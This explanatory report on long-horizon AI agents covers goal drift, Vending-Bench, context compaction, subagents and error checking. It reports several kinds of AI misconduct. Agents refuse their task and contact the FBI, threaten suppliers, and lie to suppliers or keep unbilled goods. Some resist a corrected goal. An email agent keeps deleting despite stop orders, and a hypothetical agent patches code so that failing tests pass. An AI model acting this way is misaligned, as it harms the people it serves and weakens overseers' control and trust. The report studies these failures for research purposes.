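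Knowing whose instructions take priority is evidently not enough to keep a model from drifting. In one test, the system prompt, which an agent's operator writes, set one goal and the user's first message set the opposite one. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models most prone to inheriting drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they were better at resisting drift in other tests.

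In a second simulation, the agents managed the queue in an emergency department and were told to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Sorting a queue leaves fewer choices than managing a fund, which may explain the difference. Inherited drift thus depends heavily on the task, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Such handovers are realistic, since a developer may well have a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it.

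### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents an easy job and, unlike the trading simulation, did not push them towards a particular wrong goal. An agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices and collect the takings. It instructed a second agent to do the physical work, such as filling the machine. Simulated customers' purchases depended on the price, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the value of the agent's cash and stock at the end.

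Each model attempted the task five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task for five hours. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had at least one run that went badly wrong.

Most breakdowns began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. It told its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported that there was nothing to put in it. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later.

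In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business was failing. It also misread the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the simulation, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI, and when the software prompted it to continue its mission, it refused because "the business is dead". Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier that had sent the goods, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. o3-mini's worst run stalled for about 1,300 messages because the model wrote its tool requests as ordinary sentences, which the software couldn't carry out.

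These failures began with the agents losing track of the state of their work, as the agent waiting for Alex Turner did, not with goal drift. Closing the business would have been reasonable if Claude's beliefs had been true. But they were false, and by the time Claude was refusing to sell anything, it had abandoned its goal without a good reason. An error about the state of the work can therefore turn into goal drift.

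#### Did agents fail when their memory filled up?

The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, though they could also save notes. Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which this memory filled up with the day on which sales stopped:

| Model | Memory full (average day) | Sales stopped (average day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
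| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between when a model's memory filled and when it failed was only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't fully explain the failures. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the correlation rises to about 0.81 without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, since a model that does little each day will take longer both to fill its memory and to fail.

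In the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory had filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped long before its memory was full. So a full memory didn't cause immediate failure, and an agent could fail without one. The amount of text in memory may still have mattered, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. Once the memory is full, each new message also pushes out an old one, so an agent can lose a supplier's address that it hasn't written down.

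#### The newer version

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which agents run the business for a simulated year and are scored on their final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average of $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In the 2025 test, every model used its tools much less after about 120 days, but Andon Labs finds that the top models now work at a steady rate all year. They also find good prices by haggling or changing suppliers.

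Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the best score. No person has earned that much in the test.

A low score no longer implies that an agent lost track of its goal. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on *Vending-Bench 2*, with $9,628. It recognized the test, recalled details from the original paper, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed small orders, which don't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than other agents for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. The benchmark's final result can't separate the causes. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results on such tests generally reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

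### Are the errors consistent or scattered?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made good money in some runs and contacted the FBI in another. An agent that set its prices too high in every run would be failing in a different way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much its results differ from one another when it repeats the same task. Suppose the best price for a drink is $2.00 and three agents each set a price twice:

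| Prices | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 and $2.50 | $2.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| $1.50 and $2.50 | $2.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| $2.00 and $3.00 | $2.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

The first two agents have the same error, but only the first behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong price. The researchers call the measure in the last column error-incoherence. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each run passed. Repeated failures on the same tests indicate bias, while failures that vary from run to run indicate variance.

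The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually running each question at least 30 times. Errors were more scattered on questions that made the models think longer or take more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short runs on the same question. Errors were again more scattered in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, but a model may take longer because it is already confused.

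Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones their errors were, if anything, more scattered, though this trend was noisy. The result for easy questions fits Kelly and colleagues' finding in late 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra kept failing the same few simple questions.

Random errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. Averaging a model's answers over 32 attempts cuts the variance to about 1/32 of its original value but leaves the bias unchanged. An agent can rarely do this with its actions, because an action such as placing an order can't be repeated and averaged.

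Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results support this less firmly than it may seem, because error-incoherence measures only the share of error due to variance. If a better model reduces bias² from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08, that share rises from 50% to 80% even though both have fallen. The remaining bias could still do more harm than the errors due to variance. The tasks also had clear right answers. The researchers expect bias to become the main source of error in capable models if developers train them towards a badly chosen objective.

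### Is an agent that never drifts safer?

People who delegate long tasks can't watch every step, so they need an agent to keep to the same goal throughout. Arike and colleagues illustrate drift with a programming agent that is allowed to edit only certain files. It obeys at first but gradually starts editing files in forbidden folders. They also worry that an agent might come to treat a means, such as making money, as its permanent goal. The fund-managing agents in their study that kept the profitable shares after the switch look like a mild version of this.

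But an agent that never drifts will also hold firmly to a bad goal. In a simulated emergency department used by Menon and colleagues, the agent's goal was to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, but messages urging the agent to treat the sickest first counted as pressure to drift, so a perfect score required the agent to keep favoring insured patients. Menon and colleagues add that agents currently lose track of goals, which limits how well they can deceive people over a long period. More persistent agents would lack this limit and might also resist correction.

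*Vending-Bench 2* gives agents an ordinary goal, telling them that only their bank balance after a year counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three models that kept to that goal and lied to suppliers to achieve it. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged those amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries into its notes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

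This behavior served the goal, because lower costs raise the bank balance, so it wasn't goal drift. The problem was that the goal didn't mention honesty and the models didn't act honestly without being told to. Success didn't require dishonesty, since GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

An agent should resist a stranger's email but accept a new goal from the person in charge. Menon and colleagues tested whether agents accept a new goal by rewriting the system prompt after 15 steps to specify the opposite one. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without thinking) kept pursuing the old goal, although both had resisted pressure well in the first experiment. GPT-5.1 had resisted it equally well but switched to the new goal immediately. So a model can resist pressure and still be correctable, at least when the correction is a clear instruction.

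That still leaves the operator responsible for choosing a good goal, and it applies only to written goals. Arike and colleagues didn't test goals that a model acquires in training, which an operator can't change by editing a prompt.

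## How do agents keep track of work too long for their context window?

An agent whose record outgrows its context window has to continue from a selection of what it has seen. Suppose that an agent is moving a program to a new database and has made 300 tool calls. File contents, error messages and test results almost fill its window. Most of that text no longer matters, but the agent can't finish the job properly without the following:

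| What the agent needs | In the database task |
|---|---|
| The goal and its conditions | Move all 40 tables. Don't change or delete the old database until Priya has approved the new one. |
| Decisions and their reasons | Store times in UTC, because offices in three time zones use the same tables. |
| The state of the work | 31 tables copied, 29 of them checked. Customers and refunds are still unchecked. |
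| Failed attempts | Copying the orders table in one go ran out of memory. Batches of 10,000 rows worked. |
| The next action | Check customers and refunds, then copy payments. |

A long record also takes a lot of computation well before it fills the window. The scaffold sends the whole record with every call to the model, so the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, as Bolin notes. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the final record has 100,000 tokens, but the model has received a total of about 5 million. Providers reduce the computation by reusing work from the previous call. They can reuse it only up to the first change in the prompt, so editing old text adds computation to the next call even though it makes later calls shorter.

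### Deleting old material

The simplest method is to delete the oldest turns whenever the record exceeds a limit. The agent keeps an exact copy of its recent work, but the goal and its conditions are usually near the start, so they are deleted first unless the scaffold is set to keep them.

A more careful method deletes only the results of old tool calls and leaves a short placeholder for each. The agent can see that it opened a file, and can open it again if necessary. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, reports a test of this method with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to read eight long documents about organisms used in research on ageing, take notes after each batch of four, and write a comparison. With nothing deleted, the record reached 335,279 tokens, 96% of them from file contents. When the software kept only the four latest tool results,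 the record peaked at 173,137 tokens.

This method is safe only when the agent can get the same result again. In the database task, reopening a file shows its current version, not the version before the agent edited it. The agent may also be unable to reproduce the error message from a failed copy.

### Replacing the record with a summary

Compaction usually replaces the old record with a summary that the model writes itself, often followed by the latest turns unchanged. At the next compaction, the model summarizes that summary together with the newer work, so a detail remains only if each new summary includes it.

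He also ran the ageing task with compaction. A summary of 2,783 tokens replaced everything the agent had read. It contained all three main facts that He looked for, such as the typical lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three details from the documents' appendices. The check was rough because He searched for strings such as "18" and "60", which could appear in a summary for other reasons.

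The run's log also shows that the agent skipped a step after being reminded of it. Its summary said that it had read the second batch of documents but not yet recorded its notes on them. The agent then made two keyword searches and gave its final answer without recording those notes or reopening any documents. This was only one run, but it shows that an agent can skip a required step even when its summary correctly lists that step as unfinished.

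The timing of compaction matters too. The software usually compacts at a fixed length, which is 200,000 tokens in the sample code of OpenAI's *Compaction* guide, and this may happen in the middle of a difficult repair. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trained a programming agent to decide when to compact, after finishing a stage of the work. In the database task, a good time would be just after the agent has checked a table, when pages of error messages can be reduced to one result.

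Users can't always read the summary to check whether it kept an important condition. Codex used to continue from an ordinary written summary, but OpenAI's servers now return an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

### How a bad summary misleads later work

A summary of a book can be slightly wrong without doing much harm. An agent's summary becomes its working memory and influences what it does next, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out. Suppose that compaction introduces two faults into the database task:

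| Accurate summary | Faulty summary | What the agent does after the faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Don't change or delete the old database until Priya has approved the new one. | (Missing) | It deletes the old database once it has copied the last table. |
| 31 tables copied, 29 checked. Customers and refunds are unchecked. | 31 tables copied and checked. | It never checks the customers table, where 400 rows are missing. |

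Later, the invoice tests fail for some customers. The agent treats the customers table as correct, so it looks for the fault in the invoice code and adds a rule to skip any invoice without a matching customer. The tests now pass. The agent then cleans up by deleting the old database, which held the only copy of the 400 rows.

Each action makes sense if the summary is right. Either fault could have been repaired without the other, since Priya could have restored the rows from the old database, and an agent that knew the table was unchecked would probably have found the gap. The false statement is hard to correct from within the task because an agent that believes the checks succeeded has no reason to run them, though it might have done so if it had no information about them. The next compaction will probably repeat the claim.

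Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta. Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It started deleting emails and continued despite messages such as "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists the case, based on Yue's report. The lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it ignored several recent orders to stop.

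A scaffold can protect instructions by copying them unchanged into each new record, as *AutoCompact* does with the original task. Copying only the original task might not have preserved Yue's message, which began "Check this inbox too" and so apparently followed an earlier request. The scaffold would also need to preserve conditions that users add later.

Limiting the agent's permissions is a stronger protection because it doesn't rely on the agent's memory. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the old database, a bad summary can't cause the deletion. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that better models will propose fewer invalid actions but will still need permission limits and lasting records outside the model. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements, but its argument is convincing for actions that can't be undone.

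### How much accuracy does compaction cost?

The quality of summaries affects how many tasks an agent solves. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested the model GLM-4.7-Flash on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve repairing faults in real software. The model solved 50.5% of them when it wrote its own summaries, 49% when Qwen3-30B wrote them and 55.5% when Qwen3.5-27B did. Some of the gain with Qwen3.5-27B may come from a stronger model putting better ideas about the fault into its summaries, rather than from better memory.

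Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, compared compaction with keeping the full record. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the same kind of software repairs and on research questions that require searching a collection of documents. With compaction, the model had a quarter of the window but could compact three times, so it could work through about as much text in total:

| Version of the model | Window (tokens) | Research questions solved | Software repairs solved |
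|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full record | 128,000 | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Original, compaction | 32,000 | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Trained on task success, full record | 128,000 | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Trained on task success, compaction | 32,000 | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Trained with RECAP, compaction | 32,000 | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Training on task success rewards the model only for the final result, so it is hard to tell whether a particular summary helped. RECAP also rewards a summary if the agent then acts much as it would have with the full record. For example, if the agent would check the customers table next after reading the full record, it should do the same after reading a good summary.

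Compaction lowered scores on research questions by 8.5 percentage points before training with RECAP and by only 1 point after. On software repairs, the drop was 4 points before training and 4.4 after. The repairs took about seven times as many tool calls as the research questions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder to preserve the relevant information.

Li and colleagues found that compaction could outperform a longer window. GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of software repair tasks after training with compaction and an 80,000-token window, compared with 64% after training without compaction and with a 160,000-token window. But three compactions let the first version work through up to 320,000 tokens, twice as many as the second, so Jiang and colleagues' comparison is a better measure of what summaries lose. Together, the results suggest that compaction reduces accuracy somewhat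 when the full record would have fitted into the window, but is worth that loss when it lets the agent keep working.

Models may also need to be trained with compaction to benefit from it. After training without it, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 52.5% of the repairs in a single window but only 48.2% with compaction switched on. GLM-4.5-Air improved in the same comparison, so the drop doesn't occur in every model.

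### Notes and stored records

An agent can also write notes to a file as it works and reread them later. Unlike a summary made at the last moment, a note can record a decision while the reasons for it are still in context, and the file survives if the session ends. The agent still loses whatever it didn't write down, and its notes can become outdated. A note that the customers table is finished would be more useful if it also recorded which check the agent ran and when.

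With notes, work can continue in an empty context window. Anthropic calls this a context reset. The old agent writes a file describing the state of the work and the next steps, and a new agent starts from that file. Anthropic's engineers adopted resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it estimated that it was near its context limit, a behavior they call "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't stop this, but the behavior had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, so they removed the resets and went back to compaction.

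Developers can also store the full record outside the context window and let the agent look things up in it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a log that holds every event of a session. The agent can fetch any part of it, such as the events leading up to a particular error. The log keeps everything because, according to Anthropic, nobody can reliably predict which details the agent will need later.

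The agent must still find the right passage. Many systems search for stored text close in meaning to the query, and *Long-Horizon Autonomy* warns that they can miss a relevant passage that seems to be about something else. A search for "delete old tables" might not find a message asking the agent to leave the accounts team's system alone until Friday. An agent that has forgotten a condition may not search for it at all. Stored records are therefore better for recovering details the agent knows it lacks, such as the exact text of an error, than for preserving the conditions of the task.

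*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps long text out of the context window from the start. The software stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only its length and opening. The model writes code to search the text or split it into pieces, and the code can call another model on each piece. The results are also stored in variables, and the main model receives only a short extract of anything the code prints.

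They tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the pieces. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets:

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a program's code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 ($0.13) | 58 ($1.31) | 62 ($0.11) |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 (text too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
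| Classifying and counting nearly every entry in a list | 131,000 | 44 ($0.14) | 46 ($0.13) | 56 ($0.43) |
| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58 ($0.33) |

To save money, the researchers had the much weaker GPT-5-nano write the summaries in the compaction runs, which probably lowered those scores. Compaction also suits the last two tasks poorly, because almost every line affects the answer and a summary has to leave out most lines.

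Much of the benefit on the research questions came from keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent, scored 94 on them when the documents were in a file, slightly more than the recursive method. But OpenCode scored 4.8 on the task of comparing pairs, where the recursive method scored 43.9 even when its code couldn't call another model. Calls to other models therefore account for about a quarter of the recursive method's lead over OpenCode on that task.

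The method depends on the model writing sound code. When Qwen3-Coder could make calls within calls, its score on the counting task fell from 48 to 26, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its frequent syntax errors. The texts in their tests were complete at the start and never changed, but an agent moving a database produces its record as it works, and older parts of that record become false as it changes the files.

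### One context or several agents?

An agent can hand part of the work to a subagent instead of compressing its own record. The subagent starts with an empty context window and a short brief from the main agent, and only its report enters the main agent's record. The subagent might read 100,000 tokens of code and return a list of 30 lines that need changing. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that do this internally, opening a separate context for each subproblem and passing back only the answer.

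Information can get lost both in the main agent's brief to the subagent and in the subagent's report back. If the brief doesn't mention UTC, the subagent may store payment times in local time. If the report leaves out a warning that appeared during copying, the main agent won't see it.

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, moved away from subagents for this reason. Its assistant, Rovo, used to have a separate agent for each product and a coordinating agent that saw only their summaries. When something failed, the coordinator often had to guess why. Atlassian says earlier models needed this division because they struggled with long contexts and large sets of tools. Now a single model calls all the tools and sees every result and error in one context, for up to 150 rounds.

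On difficult questions that required several tools, the new system answered 77% correctly, compared with 71% for the old one with updated models, as judged by another language model. The gain can't be credited to the single context alone, because Atlassian also raised the limit on rounds from a handful to more than a hundred, doubled the time limit and added written guides for common tasks. In live use, Atlassian's measure of user satisfaction rose by only 0.83%.

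An engineer at Anthropic reports success with the opposite design, a team of three agents that communicated through files. One expanded a short request into a detailed plan, another wrote the program, and the third tried it out and reported faults. The engineer asked this team and a single agent, all using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The team's program produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much to build.

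This was one comparison on one request, and the single agent didn't get a similar budget to test and improve its own work. So the result is clearer evidence for planning and testing than for separate contexts. When the engineer later switched to Claude Opus 4.6, the program-writing agent no longer needed to divide its work into short stages. The planner was still useful, but the tester was worth its cost only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

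Anthropic and Atlassian disagree less than their designs suggest. Anthropic's program-writing agent worked in one continuous session with compaction, which kept the most interdependent work in one context. Atlassian's new system still creates subagents for broad questions. To investigate a rise in checkout errors, for example, it can send copies of itself to search incident reports, bug reports, design documents, recent code changes and customer feedback at the same time. Subagents suit this kind of research. According to the online guide *Context Engineering*, Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent directs several others, did 90.2% better than a single agent.

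A single context is better when each step depends on the details of earlier ones, or when the agent needs to see exactly how something failed to fix it. Subagents are better when the parts of a task are independent, each involves a lot of reading, and a short report contains everything the main agent needs. They also suit checking, since a fresh agent isn't already committed to the work. In the database task, one agent should decide how the old tables correspond to the new ones and make the connected changes to the code. It could send some subagents to find every place where the program reads or writes data, and another to compare the copied tables with the originals.

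## How can mistakes be caught and repaired before they spread?

To repair a mistake, an agent has to detect that something is wrong, find the cause, undo the damage and resume its work. All of this gets harder the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

Suppose an agent is writing a billing program for an online shop. At step 10 it writes a function that looks up a product's price, but it forgets to include sales tax. The invoices, refunds and sales reports it builds later all use this function. At step 30 it notices that refunds are too low and adds the tax in the refund code, without finding out why it was missing. At step 45 it emails invoices to 200 customers.

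| | Error found at step 11 | Error found at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting it | A test of the function fails | The sales report shows no tax |
| Locating the cause | The agent has made only one change | The agent has made about forty changes, and the report itself is not at fault |
| Undoing the damage | Correct one line | Correct the function, remove the extra tax from refunds, send 200 new invoices |
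| Resuming | Go on to the next step | Retest everything that uses the function, then go on |

If the agent corrected only the function at step 50, refunds would include the tax twice. It also can't unsend the emails. It can send a correction, but some customers may already have paid the wrong amount.

*ChainSWE* (2026) measured how often agents' earlier work causes later failures by having them fix several bugs in the same program, one after another. On the second and third bugs, the agent's earlier patches caused 48% of failures. Where the researchers could trace the problem to a single file, the earlier patch had usually left out something that the later fix needed.

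### Voting on every step

One way to avoid discovering mistakes late is to check each step before taking the next. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

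The system makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes, then passes the position from that answer to the next step. The prompt doesn't grow as the task goes on, so the model never has to process a long record.

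To see how reliable such a vote is, suppose that the model gives the correct answer with probability p and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Whenever the correct answer wins, it has exactly k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping all the votes turns this into a win for the wrong answer, which is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ. The probability that the correct answer wins is therefore

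1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

To find the chance of completing the whole puzzle, we raise this to the power of 1,048,575. With p = 0.99:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of choosing wrongly at one step | Expected wrong choices in the puzzle | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

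Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about one vote per step and makes wrong choices 99 times rarer. The system could therefore handle a puzzle 99 times as long with the same chance of success.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in a thousand steps, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. When Shojaee and colleagues had asked models to write out the whole solution at once, success rates collapsed beyond five or six discs.

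The result depends on conditions that most work doesn't meet. The researchers knew how to divide the puzzle into steps, and they gave the model the strategy. Each step had a right answer, which the model gave more often than any wrong one. Software could tell whether two answers matched. An agent designing a database, by contrast, might get five different acceptable answers from five calls.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But when the researchers kept very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than chance would explain. Discarding those answers reduced the problem, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

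### A few hard steps

Voting works much less well when the errors are concentrated on a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue pieces have to swap sides along a row by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces of each colour, this takes only 195 moves, but o4-mini never solved it with one call per move, even with voting.

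The model was almost always right on most moves. On a few it was wrong more than half the time, often because it dropped a piece when copying out a long row of identical ones. Suppose that it is always right on 194 moves and right 40% of the time on the last. Its average accuracy is 99.7%, and if every move had that accuracy, a lead of three votes would make success almost certain. But on the hard move the formula gives

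1 / (1 + (0.6 / 0.4)³) = 23%

The vote is now less reliable than a single answer, and requiring a larger lead makes it even less reliable. The system also can't recover, because the next call receives only the faulty position and has no earlier moves to compare it with. Pushkin and Abbé call this a no-recovery bottleneck.

The LEAD method begins by asking the model for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts that move. If they don't, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

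Looking ahead can reveal that a wrong move leads to a contradiction. Starting earlier also helps, because a move that is hard at the start of an answer may be easier in the middle. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 15-piece puzzle right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

| Model and pieces per colour | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
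|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 16-piece puzzle but never the shorter 15-piece one, so whether a run met a hard step evidently mattered more than its length. LEAD was more reliable than voting but used more tokens. On the 13-piece puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting.

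LEAD also relies on disagreement among answers to reveal a hard step. On the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, the first answers often agreed on the same mistake, so the researchers had to raise the number of first votes to 70. A short program that counted the pieces would have caught a missing one immediately. Pushkin and Abbé didn't allow such tools because they wanted to study what the models could do unaided.

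### Who should check the work?

The easiest check to arrange is for the model to review its own answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tried this with five models, giving them no outside information about whether they were right. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Right at first | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Right after review |
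|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert-level questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

On the first task, the model can check its answer against each condition, which is much easier than finding the answer. On the other tasks, it often has little more information when reviewing its answer than it had when first giving it. When asked to review its clue in a word-association game, Haiku replaced it in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

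Reviews are riskier for an agent that is usually right, because they can spoil more correct steps. In the multiple-choice reasoning test, Haiku changed 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The models in Sinha and colleagues' study also made mistakes while checking their running totals.

Small models gain little from writing hints for themselves. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), such hints raised accuracy by an average of 4.4%, and many were vague or illogical. Models sometimes correct themselves without being asked. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in another 45%. In the remaining 28%, the error led to a wrong answer.

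A different model may notice what the first one misses. Pushkin and Abbé found that models struggled with largely different moves of the same puzzle, so combining votes from different models might prevent some agreement on wrong answers, though they didn't test this. But a second model that reads only the agent's record may accept the same false premise. *FALAT* (2026) therefore recommends judging the record against an independent account of what the agent should have done. In the billing example, the checker would need the shop's requirement that prices include tax.

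Programs and tests can provide evidence that neither model has. In *SWE-CHAIN* (2026), agents upgraded nine Python packages through a series of releases, each time building on their own earlier code. If the code wouldn't run, they got one chance to fix it. This raised the share of new-feature tests that Claude Opus 4.7 passed only from 58.3% to 60.8%, but it raised the model's score on a measure that penalizes breaking existing features from 67.4% to 80.6%. That makes sense, since a fault that stops a program from running can disable many features at once, but fixing it doesn't add features the agent never wrote.

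Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend and reorganize a growing Python program. Unit tests, which check small parts of a program, ran at each step, and a model that failed got one chance to correct its code. GPT-5 completed the longest chains of steps and recovered most often, but some smaller models also recovered well even though their chains were shorter. The ability to repair mistakes is therefore partly separate from the ability to avoid them, and Schweim and Ahmad want developers to treat repair as its own goal.

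People can notice that a requirement makes no sense or that a test checks the wrong thing, but reviewing runs takes them a long time. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes to diagnose a single failed run, and more than 62 hours for all 170. Having someone read every step of a long run would be impractical, but asking someone to look at one invoice before the agent sends 200 is much more reasonable.

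### Faulty checks

A check can be wrong too. If the billing agent writes a test that expects prices without tax, the faulty function will pass and the correct one will fail. An agent that trusts the test will undo a good repair. The agent that wrote the function is especially likely to write such a test, since it may misread the requirement the same way again.

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and that a check catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It raises about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false. An agent that only re-examines the flagged steps loses some time, but one that changes them may create more errors than it removes. A person who receives these alarms may start dismissing them without reading them.

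### Finding where things went wrong

An agent can "fail silently", as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts it, so that an early bad decision only becomes visible many steps later. Somebody then has to search the record for the cause, whereas a program that crashes usually reports where it stopped.

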